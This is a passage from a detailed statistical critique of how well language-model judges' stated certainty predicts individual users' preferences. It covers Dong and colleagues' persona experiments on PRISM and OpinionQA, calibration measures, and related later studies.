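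This calculation ignores differences among ratings on the same side of 80. GPT-4o's ratings varied more, so its full range of ratings probably carries more information than Llama 3's. Llama 3 might also have done better with a stricter threshold, since its few predictions with a certainty of around 90 were right about 95% of the time on both datasets. The experiment clearly shows that the same threshold affects different models very differently.

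### How precise are the figures?

A confident group of 120 cases leaves considerable uncertainty about the true accuracy. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. For GPT-4o's confident cases, this gives roughly 83% to 94% on PRISM and 76% to 84% on OpinionQA. The intervals for its remaining cases are about 67% to 73% and 58% to 62%. Neither pair overlaps, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gains. But the data are also compatible with a true accuracy somewhat below 80% for the confident cases on OpinionQA.

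The intervals assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for both datasets. OpinionQA contributes only 15 questions. If one of them divides people sharply by party, the judge may be confident and correct about many respondents for the same reason, and another question might mislead it about many at once.

Statisticians often allow for such grouping by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases within a group. GPT-4o's 480 confident cases average 32 per question. If *ρ* were 0.05, the variance would be 2.55 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 74% to 86%. *ρ* is unknown, and the interval would be wider still if most of the confident cases came from a few questions.

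PRISM has a similar problem, because several test cases may come from the same person. It contains over 8,000 conversations from 1,500 participants, more than five per person on average. Some people are also much easier to predict than others. In a study by He and colleagues, personalized judges' average accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66% on helpfulness, with three possible answers. If people in PRISM differ as much, 120 cases from a few participants would be less informative than 120 cases from different people.

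GPT-4o's confident predictions match the person more often, but this need not be because the profile gave it more information about that person. One PRISM answer may be so much better than the other that almost anyone would prefer it. Even with only three facts in the profile, GPT-4o's confident predictions on PRISM were 90% accurate.

Dong and colleagues compare the accuracy of confident predictions with the agreement of over 80% that Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported for ordinary judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. This comparison favors the personalized judges, because GPT-4o reached that level on PRISM and OpinionQA only after Dong and colleagues excluded most of its predictions.

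### Comparison with human guesses

Dong and colleagues also claim that GPT-4o beats people on high-certainty cases. The comparison uses the 300 OpinionQA cases described earlier, each with guesses from three annotators who had the same instructions as the models, including the certainty scale. The certainty of a majority guess was the average rating from the annotators who chose it.

| Prediction | All cases | Confident cases | Remaining cases |
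|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3% (187/300) | 79.2% (38/48) | 59.1% (149/252) |
| Human majority | 63.3% (190/300) | 71.4% (30/42) | 62.0% (160/258) |

On confident cases, GPT-4o was 7.7 points ahead, but this difference is well within chance. Its standard error is

√(0.792 × 0.208/48 + 0.714 × 0.286/42) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +26 points. If GPT-4o and the human majority were equally accurate when confident, a difference at least this large would still appear about 40% of the time. Detecting a true difference of this size reliably would take around 480 confident cases on each side, ten times as many as the study had.

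The two confident groups also contain different cases: the 48 in which GPT-4o was confident and the 42 in which the annotators were. One group may have had easier questions. A direct comparison would score GPT-4o's and the human majority's predictions on the same cases, for example by checking how often the annotators were right in GPT-4o's 48.

The data do give some support to the narrower claim that GPT-4o's confidence was more informative than the annotators'. GPT-4o was 20 points more accurate on its confident cases than on the rest, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 points, which agrees with the result from the full dataset. The human majority was only 9 points more accurate on its confident cases, and that difference could easily be due to chance. However, 42 confident human cases are too few to establish that GPT-4o's confidence was more informative.

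The larger GPT-4o sample in the paper's appendix comes from counting each case three times, once for each annotator. The appendix lists GPT-4o as correct in 114 of 144 confident cases, compared with 94 of 146 for individual annotators, but GPT-4o made only one prediction per case, so its actual result is 38 of 48. Its 15-point lead would be strong evidence if the 144 cases were separate (*p* ≈ 0.005), but with 48 cases it is borderline (*p* ≈ 0.04). Even the second figure doesn't account for many of the human guesses concerning the same cases or coming from the same annotator.

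The individual figures suggest that GPT-4o, when confident, may be more accurate than one confident stranger, which is a lower standard than the majority of three.

The annotators often disagreed with each other. Dong and colleagues report an average agreement of 59.7% between two annotators and call this reasonably high, but random guessing between two possible answers would produce 50% agreement.

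Dong and colleagues also cite *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* by Rescala, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), which they say suggests that language models can match people at judging whether an argument will resonate with someone with particular attributes. This supports the finding that GPT-4o and human strangers perform similarly overall, but does not address whether GPT-4o does better when it is confident.

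### Have newer models been tested?

No known replication of this experiment uses models from 2025 or 2026, so its main result is untested on current models. Several later studies combine some of the experiment's elements, but each lacks at least one that a replication would need.

The PERSONAJUDGE study by He and colleagues has first-person labels and uses each person's past choices, but its main results don't include stated confidence. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) examines stated confidence in judges that assess whether documents are relevant to a search. The judges' personalities are simulated, so their confident judgments can't be checked against a real person's choices.

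*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) comes closer to predicting individual survey respondents. It built "digital twins", language models that answer surveys on behalf of particular crowd workers. The system used the model's answer when the model's confidence exceeded 75% and otherwise asked the worker. The model did not state this confidence, which came from the token probability of the predicted rating.

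When the twin was confident, its answers differed from the worker's by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, over 1,933 responses. The researchers describe this as a high degree of accuracy. Showing that confidence helped would also require comparing this error with the error on the questions the system passed to the worker. An average error of nearly one point could also be large if most workers' answers fell within a narrow range.

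The most relevant recent evidence comes from *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), which used about 10,000 post-game surveys from five Major League Baseball teams. Each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10 and written about it. A model read only the text, predicted the rating, and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. As in Dong and colleagues' prompt, the label was meant to reflect how clear and strong the evidence was.

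With GPT-4.1 and the better of two prompts, 75% of high-confidence predictions fell within one point of the fan's rating, compared with 45% of medium-confidence ones. The average error was 1.06 points for high-confidence predictions and 1.86 for medium-confidence ones. Hong and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5.2, a newer model. This is evidence that the stated confidence of more recent models can help predict whether they have judged a person correctly.

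However, the gain from using only confident predictions was small. High-confidence predictions made up 81% of the total, so excluding the rest raised the share within one point of the person's rating from 69% to 75%. One in four confident predictions was still off by two points or more. In one extreme case, a fan began by describing a single bad incident but rated the experience 9, and the model predicted 2.

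The ratings were also easy to approximate because about 65% of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10. A rule that always predicted 9 would have come within one point almost as often as the best model did. Predictions were most accurate for fans whose text contained only positive language, with 86% within one point. If the high-confidence group contained many such fans, part of its advantage would reflect how common high ratings are. Hong and colleagues, who work for Dimension Labs and ran the analysis on its platform, recommend using the confidence labels to decide which predictions need human review.

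The task is also easier than personalized judging in one important respect, because the fan's text describes the experience that the fan rated, whereas a personalized judge often has only demographic facts. GPT-4.1's gain on fan surveys could be larger or smaller with a sparse profile.

GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting the fans' ratings overall, and with the same prompt it came within one point slightly less often (67%, compared with 69%). A newer model therefore doesn't necessarily match people better. The confidence threshold may not carry over either. If a current judge's confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, as Qwen3-32B's did with film reviews, a threshold of 80 would keep most of its predictions, and those could be little more accurate than the full set.

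## How well calibrated is the stated confidence?

On PRISM, GPT-4o's predictions with a stated certainty of 80 or more were right 90% of the time, so its confidence was somewhat informative. But we can't tell from this result whether a certainty of 80 corresponds to any particular accuracy, or whether it would mean the same thing on another task. Both matter to anyone who takes the number at face value or reuses a threshold.

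### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should match the person's choice. Discrimination is how reliably the judge gives right predictions higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. A judge can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

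The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the predictions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated judge would score 0 on a very large sample. On a small one, chance alone produces some error.

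The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A lower score is better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a high score could come from poor calibration, poor discrimination or both.

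AUROC is the chance that a correct prediction has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. It measures discrimination, not calibration, so subtracting 20 points from every confidence score would leave it unchanged.

Suppose judge P makes 20 predictions. It states 95% confidence for ten and gets nine right, and states 85% for the other ten and gets five right. Judge Q makes the same predictions but states 70% every time. The last row shows judge P with its 95s changed to 90s and its 85s changed to 50s.

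| Judge | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| P, with corrected numbers | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Judge P's ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.85| = 0.20. Pairing each of its 14 right predictions with each of its 6 wrong ones gives 14 × 6 = 84 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 45 pairs and ties in 34. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (45 + 17)/84 = 0.74.

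Judge P is badly overconfident, but it is more useful for abstention than judge Q. Keeping only judge P's predictions with a stated confidence of 95 raises accuracy from 70% to 90% at 50% coverage. Judge Q is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but it states the same confidence for every prediction, so its confidence cannot help decide which ones to keep. Judge P is also easier to fix, because a researcher with some labelled cases can correct its numbers, whereas changing judge Q's single number would not make it informative.

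### Accuracy at each level of certainty

Dong and colleagues plot how often each judge was right at certainty levels from 40 to 90, counting anything below 40 as 40 and anything above 90 as 90. The table shows the three combinations of judge and dataset that have a percentage at all six levels.

| Stated certainty | GPT-4o on OpinionQA | GPT-4o on PRISM | Command R+ on PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 52% | 64% | 63% |
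| 50 | 65% | 64% | 58% |
| 60 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 70 | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| 80 | 79% | 90% | 86% |
| 90 or more | 96% | 94% | 91% |

Accuracy generally rises with stated certainty in all three columns, so certainty helps somewhat to distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones. The small reversals at the lower end may be noise.

However, the same stated certainty corresponds to different accuracy on different tasks. At a certainty of 80, GPT-4o was right 79% of the time on OpinionQA and 90% on PRISM. At 40 or less, its accuracy was close to chance on OpinionQA but almost two-thirds on PRISM, perhaps because one PRISM answer is often better for almost anyone.

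On Personal Reddit, GPT-4o's accuracy falls as its stated certainty rises, from 100% at the lowest level shown to 89% at the highest. GPT-4o made only 29 errors, so the decline could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who carried over the threshold of 80 would discard more than half of the predictions without improving accuracy.

Empathetic Conversations has the opposite problem. GPT-4o was right only 43% and 38% of the time at the two lowest confidence levels shown, which is worse than guessing, though those levels may include few cases. Its accuracy was only 66% at the highest level below 80.

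Dong and colleagues suggest that the share of high-certainty predictions can indicate how difficult a task is, but it is a rough guide at best. It fits the extremes, where GPT-4o stated a confidence of 80 or more in 46% of cases on Personal Reddit and in under 1% on Empathetic Conversations. Between those extremes, GPT-4o was confident slightly more often on OpinionQA (16%) than on PRISM (12%), even though its overall accuracy was nine points lower on OpinionQA.

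### Was GPT-4o overconfident?

If a certainty of 70 means a 70% chance of being right, GPT-4o was nearly calibrated on OpinionQA at stated certainties between 60 and 80, where its accuracy was within 4 points of the stated number. On PRISM it was underconfident at every level, by 4 to 24 points.

That reading fails at the bottom of the scale, because a guess is right about half the time. An alternative is to read the scale as running from 50% accuracy to 100%, so that a stated certainty of *c* corresponds to an accuracy of 50 + *c*/2. A certainty of 70 then corresponds to 85% accuracy, and 80 to 90%. On this reading, GPT-4o was overconfident on OpinionQA at every level except the highest. On PRISM, it was overconfident up to 70 and almost exactly calibrated above that.

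The prompt defined the numbers by the strength of the evidence in the profile, so it supports neither reading. Dong and colleagues' results can therefore show that GPT-4o's certainty tracked accuracy and that the relationship changed between datasets, but not whether the model was overconfident in general.

We also can't calculate an exact ECE, because that requires the number of predictions at each level, which the figure shows only as bar heights. Folding the extreme values into the end levels also hides the stated number, so certainties of 10 and 40 both appear as 40. Even if we assume that every prediction sat exactly on its level and read the scale as a percentage, the printed percentages and totals for GPT-4o on OpinionQA are compatible with an ECE anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.12. The ECE would be close to 0 if nearly all the predictions below 80 were at 60, and about 0.12 if they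 were all at 40 or 50.

GPT-4o was right in 80.2% of its 480 confident cases on OpinionQA, barely above its accuracy at the 80 level. If the confident group consists of levels 80 and 90, only about 20 to 50 of those cases were at 90 or more. The 96% accuracy at that level therefore comes from a few dozen predictions about 15 questions.

### Confidence when the judge plays a character

The wording of a prompt can change a model's stated confidence even when the evidence stays the same. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* tested this by telling models to adopt a personality based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). It used one instruction for a high level and one for a low level of each trait, and compared all ten with a default prompt that had no personality.

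The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-v3. Each graded from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, using three collections that had human grades. A second prompt then showed the model its own grade and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the grade was correct. Three of the models graded both with and without a prompt that broke the task into steps, which made 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection.

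The study measured confidence with three scores, all of which run from 0 to 1, with higher being better:

- *R*ₒ = 1 − average confidence on wrong answers, which penalizes overconfidence.
- *R*ᵤ = average confidence on right answers, which penalizes underconfidence.
- HMR = 2*R*ₒ*R*ᵤ/(*R*ₒ + *R*ᵤ), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low.

Low conscientiousness beat the default on *R*ₒ and HMR in all 24 combinations. High neuroticism also improved HMR, except for DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3 8B when they graded without the step-by-step prompt. High conscientiousness tended to have the reverse effect, making several models more confident whether they were right or wrong.

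The improvement may be less useful than it looks from these scores, because lowering confidence on every answer can raise HMR. A model that stated the same confidence *c* for every answer would have an HMR of 2*c*(1 − *c*). If it always stated 50%, it would score 0.5, higher than nearly every result in the study, although its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

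The table shows two of the 24 combinations. TREC DL 2020 and LLMJudge are two of the search collections, and the GPT-4o-mini results come from the prompt without steps.

| Model and collection | Personality | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TREC DL 2020 | None | 97% | 89% | 0.21 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 95% | 80% | 0.33 |
| | High neuroticism | 95% | 78% | 0.36 |
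| GPT-4o-mini, LLMJudge | None | 87% | 76% | 0.38 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 75% | 69% | 0.44 |
| | High neuroticism | 38% | 56% | 0.41 |

For GPT-4o, both personalities lowered confidence mainly on wrong answers, which is a real improvement. For GPT-4o-mini, high neuroticism made the model more confident when wrong than when right, yet HMR still rose. Keeping only that model's most confident grades would probably have lowered its accuracy.

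A fairer check is the difference between average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers, which equals *R*ₒ + *R*ᵤ − 1. Low conscientiousness widened this difference in 21 of the 24 combinations, so its benefit usually went beyond a general drop in confidence. The researchers suggest that a careless character is less committed to defending its judgments. But the personality also changed the grades, which matched the human grades slightly less well for most models, so the right and wrong answers being compared are not the same with and without it.

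The results for high neuroticism are easier to explain. The model was instructed to mention its fears and doubts and to voice insecurity, so it may have stated lower confidence simply because it was following the prompt. This acted doubt differs from the doubt a personalized judge should report, which is about whether a profile contains enough information to predict someone's choice.

In Dong and colleagues' prompt, the persona describes the user whose preference the judge must predict, while in the personality study it describes the judge. A judge can easily confuse the two. The profiles for Empathetic Conversations include Big Five scores, so a judge might state low certainty because the writer is anxious, even if her anxiety makes the essay easy to identify. This risk is probably greater with prompts that tell the model to be the user. Nobody appears to have measured this risk in personalized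 judging.

A judge's low certainty could reflect doubt about what the user would prefer, or it could imitate the user's own doubt. One could test this by giving the judge the same profile twice, once as a description of the user and once as a role to play, and comparing its certainty on the same cases. Imitating an anxious user should lower certainty on most questions, whereas doubt about the user should be greater on questions that the profile doesn't help to answer.

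### Newer models on other tasks

The most relevant recent evidence about stated confidence comes from tasks with a correct answer and no persona. It suggests newer models can still be badly calibrated, and that their confidence may partly reflect something other than the chance of being right.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer factual and academic questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model was given its own answer and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The models were not told about this step before they stated their confidence.

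Stated confidence predicted the later decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For correctness, it ranged from 0.51 (barely better than chance) to 0.77. The same pattern appeared in models that reasoned before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

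This gap could appear even if confidence measured only correctness. If a model withheld every answer below some confidence cutoff, its confidence would perfectly predict whether it answered, but even an excellent estimate of correctness would sometimes be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by the answer's token probability. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted whether the model would answer (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

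The argument assumes that stated confidence contains almost no evidence about correctness beyond what token probability already captures. That is plausible for those four models, where token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. It is less plausible for the reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven cases where the two could be compared.

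Kumaran also examined the internal state of Google's Gemma 4 31B immediately after it answered. A simple classifier trained on that state predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. The model had not yet received the prompt about withholding answers, so that prompt is less likely to have created the pattern.

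If personalized judges behave similarly, a high stated confidence may partly reflect the judge's readiness to stand by its verdict. The judge might then abstain in the same cases where it states low confidence, but this agreement wouldn't show that either signal is reliable. Both could come from the same internal tendency and still be poor guides to the user's preference. Testing whether they predict that preference requires first-person labels.

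Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a newer model on multiple-choice questions about court opinions. Each question showed a passage from an opinion that cites an earlier case, and asked which of five statements described what the earlier case had decided. In about 31% of the questions, Demir replaced the correct statement with one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

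In a pilot on 1,000 items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each item. When no statement was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those wrong picks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. Two decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text, had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items.

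Even so, GPT-6 Luna's confidence was useful for abstention. Withholding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% reduced wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by using a decision model to veto doubtful answers. Like judge P, GPT-6 Luna was badly overconfident but gave somewhat lower confidence when it was more likely to be wrong. The suitable threshold was very high, and finding it required labelled data.

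This was a small pilot with one prompt on American case law. A missing legal statement is also only a loose analogy for persona sparsity, because a personalized judge with an uninformative profile still has the right answer among its options and will often guess it. But one 2026 benchmark used GPT-6 Luna as a judge with user profiles, and the pilot gives good reason to check the model's stated confidence against real users' choices before relying on it in that role.

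### Training a judge to state calibrated probabilities

Developers can also train a judge to state better-calibrated confidence. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to state the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer answer B to answer A. An ordinary judge learns only which answer most people prefer, so it treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote. A judge trained on the full split should be able to state 51% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

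Their first method, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model the share of annotators who preferred B and trains it to write that number. This requires several votes on each pair of answers. Their second method, reinforcement learning, requires only one. The model states a probability *p* that B is preferred, and it then receives a reward based on a single vote *y*, which is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise:

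reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)².

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and it encourages the model to state the true share. If a share *q* of annotators prefers B, the average reward for stating *p* is

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²,

which is highest when *p* = *q*. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer B. Stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70 and stating 50% earns 0.75. The model never sees the figure of 70%, but over many similar cases it does best by learning it. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

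Both methods used 50,000 votes in total. Supervised training used ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, while reinforcement learning used one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. The table, where lower values are better, compares these methods with the untrained models' stated confidence and with temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts token probabilities using held-out labels.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: ECE | Gemma 2 9B: Brier score | Qwen2.5 7B: ECE | Qwen2.5 7B: Brier score |
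|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning, no training | 0.087 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

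Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the best Brier scores for both models and clearly improved Qwen's calibration. Gemma's ECE after this training was no better than that of the untrained model after reasoning, and slightly worse than with temperature scaling. Much of Gemma's gain in Brier score therefore came from better predictions. Its agreement with the majority vote rose from 78% without training to 87%.

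Demir's results show that two models can be equally well calibrated and still differ in discrimination. He trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the probabilities from a decision model called Jev and another on the correct answers. Training reduced the ECE of both copies from 0.50 to about 0.02. But the copy trained on correct answers was better at detecting when the correct legal statement was missing, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the other copy.

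### A probability about people is not a probability about one person

The judges that Li and colleagues trained, like the simulated annotators, estimate how a population divides. Even a perfect estimate of that split can be a poor prediction for one person.

Suppose 100 users ask where to stay in Lisbon, and 70 prefer answer B, which recommends a hostel, to answer A, which recommends a hotel. Of the 50 students in the group, 45 prefer B, as do 25 of the other 50 users. A judge that ignores the profiles and states a 70% chance of B for everyone is perfectly calibrated over the whole group, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. But it is underconfident about the students and overconfident about everyone else. A judge that uses the profiles can state 90% for students and 50% for the others. It is also calibrated, its Brier score falls to 0.17, and its confidence can be used to decide which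 predictions to keep.

The two kinds of probability also respond differently to new information. The 70% reflects disagreement among users, so collecting more votes would make it more precise without moving it towards 0 or 100%. The 90% for a student reflects what the judge doesn't know about her. She may be sure she wants a hotel, and a profile that mentioned her dislike of shared rooms would change the prediction. So a population judge's 50% shows that people are divided, but not whether this user's profile would make their preference clear.

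The reward that Li and colleagues used could be adapted to individuals. The judge would receive the user's persona and the two answers, and its reward would depend on that user's own choice. One choice per case would be enough, and the judge would do best to state the share of people with the same profile who would choose B. With a sparse profile, that share would often be close to the share in the whole population, so the judge would learn to rely on the profile only where it is informative.

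Li and colleagues did not test whether their judge's probabilities match how real people vote. They trained it to match the overall split of votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted with randomly chosen personas. Good calibration against those votes shows that a model can learn to predict another model's simulated population. Li and colleagues also report that their trained Gemma agreed with human annotators 73% of the time on a separate dataset, but that figure measures its verdicts, not its probabilities.

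A personalized version would need first-person labels from many users for training and checking the result. Its developers should also check calibration separately for different kinds of user, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out to give an overall ECE of 0, as they do for the students and non-students in the example.

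## Is the judge confident about the person or about the answers?

GPT-4o's confident predictions on PRISM were right 90% of the time. This may be because the profile revealed what the person would prefer, or because one answer was so much better that nearly everyone would have preferred it. In the second case, the judge could have done just as well without the profile. On OpinionQA, the equivalent of a better answer is a survey option that most respondents choose.

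The difference matters because researchers use personalized judges to test whether a system adapts to its users. If high confidence mostly reflects a gap in quality between the answers, keeping only the confident cases leaves a judge that is good at assessing general quality, which ordinary judges can already do.

### How a judge can be right without using the persona

Suppose 1,000 users each choose between two answers. In 120 of the pairs, one answer is plainly better, perhaps because the other gets a basic fact wrong, and 90% of those users prefer the better one. In the other 880, the difference in quality is small, and 70% prefer the better one. A judge ignores the users' profiles and always picks the better answer. It states a certainty of 85 when the difference is large and 60 when it is small.

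| Gap between the answers | Pairs | Users who prefer the better answer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (certainty 85) | 120 | 90% | 108 |
| Small (certainty 60) | 880 | 70% | 616 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 72.4% | 724 |

GPT-4o's actual results on PRISM were 108 out of 120 and 612 out of 871. The example uses the same numbers to show that a judge with no information about any user could have produced them. The judge in the example is wrong only about users who differ from the majority.

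Now suppose the two answers in each of the 120 pairs differ only in style. Users split evenly between the two styles, but each user's profile indicates which one they like. A judge that reads the profiles might also get 108 right, so the two judges would have the same accuracy on their confident cases. If the profiles were removed, the judge that picks the better answer would still get 108 right, while the judge that relies on profiles would get about 60. Giving each judge the profile of a randomly chosen user would have the same effect.

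A real judge probably uses information about both the person and the answers, and there is some evidence that general quality influences judgments that are supposed to be about the user. In *APM* (2026), the language model gpt-oss-120b rated the personalization of replies on a scale from 1 to 10. Replies from Qwen3.5-27B scored 16% to 30% higher than replies from the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, although neither model had any information about a user. Giving the judge a user profile narrowed the gap but did not close it. The experiment measured ratings, not stated confidence, but if general quality affects a judge's personalization ratings, it could easily affect the judge's stated confidence too.

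### Accuracy without a persona

Dong and colleagues also ran a judge with no persona on three of their datasets. They left out Personal Reddit because its task makes no sense without a profile. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above the 50% expected by chance remained without the persona.

| Dataset | With persona | Without persona | Difference (points) | Above-chance accuracy that remained |
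|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 72.8% | 68.5% | 4.3 | 81% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 57.5% | 6.0 | 56% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 59.1% | 49.8% | 9.3 | None |

On PRISM, most of the judge's success did not depend on the persona. On OpinionQA, a little over half of it did not.

It is unclear which model produced these figures. The caption labels them as Command R+'s, but the accuracies with a persona match those for GPT-4o in the paper's main table. If the figures without a persona do come from Command R+, the comparison mixes two models, and the persona improved Command R+'s accuracy by only 3.5 to 4.3 points on each dataset.

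On Empathetic Conversations, a judge with no profile can only guess which essay the person wrote, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the profile. Yet GPT-4o stated a certainty of 80 or more in only four of these cases. The profile is also the only guide on Personal Reddit, but there GPT-4o was confident 46% of the time. High confidence can therefore come from a profile, at least when the profile and the text contain matching facts.

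The figures cover all cases, so they don't show how much the persona helped in the confident ones. On PRISM, a gain of 4.3 points is a net 43 extra correct predictions out of 991. If all 43 were among the 120 confident cases, a judge without a persona would have got 65 of those right, or 54%, which would mean that GPT-4o's confidence was mostly about the person. If none of them were, a judge without a persona would have got 108 right, the same number as with the persona, which would mean that the persona made no net difference to GPT-4o's accuracy when it was confident.

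### What happened when the profile shrank

Dong and colleagues tested whether confidence depends on the persona by removing most of the persona's details. They gave the judge only three facts (education, location and ethnicity) and then only one. They expected the judge to be confident less often when it had less information. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's predictions had a certainty of at least 80, and how many of those were correct. The last row comes from the June 2024 preprint and the others from the version published later that year.

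| Facts in the profile | OpinionQA: confident cases | Correct | PRISM: confident cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (ten on OpinionQA, nine on PRISM) | 480 | 80% | 120 | 90% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 239 | 83% | 115 | 90% |
| Education | 26 | 25 of 26 | 0 | – |
| Ethnicity | 21 | 16 of 21 | 0 | – |
| Location | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Religion (preprint) | 10 | 4 of 10 | 92 | 88% |

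On OpinionQA, the number of confident cases halved when the profile had three facts and fell below 1% of the total when it had one. This is the best evidence in the study that GPT-4o's confidence depends on the profile. But the prompt told the judge to rate the strength of the evidence in the profile, so GPT-4o may have stated lower numbers only because the profile was short. Replacing the missing facts with irrelevant ones, such as the respondent's shoe size, would test this, because it would keep the profile's length but remove the information.

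The three-fact profile also left out party and ideology, which are probably the most useful facts for predicting political opinions. GPT-4o was still confident in 239 cases and right in 83% of them. Ethnicity and education may have been enough to predict the answers to some questions, or most respondents may have chosen the same option.

On PRISM, removing six of the nine facts hardly changed anything. In their preprint, Dong and colleagues attribute this to large differences in quality between the answers, which often make the preferred one obvious whatever the persona. The explanation is reasonable, but it undermines their use of confidence as a measure of persona sparsity. If GPT-4o stated a confidence of 80 or more because one answer was better, it was not following the prompt's evidence scale.

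Contrary to what the researchers expected, Command R+ was confident more often when it had less information about the person. With three facts instead of nine, the number of PRISM cases it was confident about rose from 149 to 305, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 89% to 74%. Anyone using its confidence to detect thin profiles would have concluded that the shorter profiles were more informative.

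### The two versions of the paper disagree

The single-fact results for PRISM differ between the two versions. In the preprint, GPT-4o was confident in 92 cases when it knew only the person's religion. In the published version, it was never confident when it knew education, ethnicity or location alone. The choice of fact could explain part of the difference, but religion is unlikely to be decisive in 92 cases when the other three facts are decisive in none.

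The accuracies are also hard to reconcile. With one fact, GPT-4o scored 59% to 61% on PRISM in the published version, well below the 68.5% reported for a judge with no persona. Learning where someone lives should not lower a judge's accuracy that much. In the preprint, GPT-4o scored 72.7% with religion alone, which is close to its accuracy with the full profile and fits the explanation about answer quality much better. The published tests also used fewer cases (818 to 860 instead of about 990), so the researchers may have changed the set-up between versions.

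The published appendix still describes only a minimal change in confidence on PRISM, which fits the preprint's 92 cases but contradicts the zeros in the published version. The fall from 120 to 115 with three facts is safer to rely on because it is the same in both versions.

Several published percentages also disagree with the counts printed beneath them:

- For GPT-4o's remaining cases on OpinionQA, the table gives 53.8% with location, 69.8% with ethnicity and 65.6% with education. The counts give 58.3%, 57.6% and 58.1%.
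- For Command R+'s remaining cases on PRISM with the full profile, the table gives 69.0% next to a count of 160 out of 164, which would be 97.6%. That count belongs to Personal Reddit. The main table has 587 out of 852, or 68.9%.

The counts are more believable for OpinionQA, because an accuracy of 69.8% with ethnicity alone would beat the full profile's 63.5%, and a chart in the same paper gives an overall accuracy of 58.1% for education, which matches the count. If the counts are right, giving GPT-4o a single fact about the person barely changed its accuracy from the 57.5% it had with no persona.

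### Fifteen questions are too few to separate the question from the respondent

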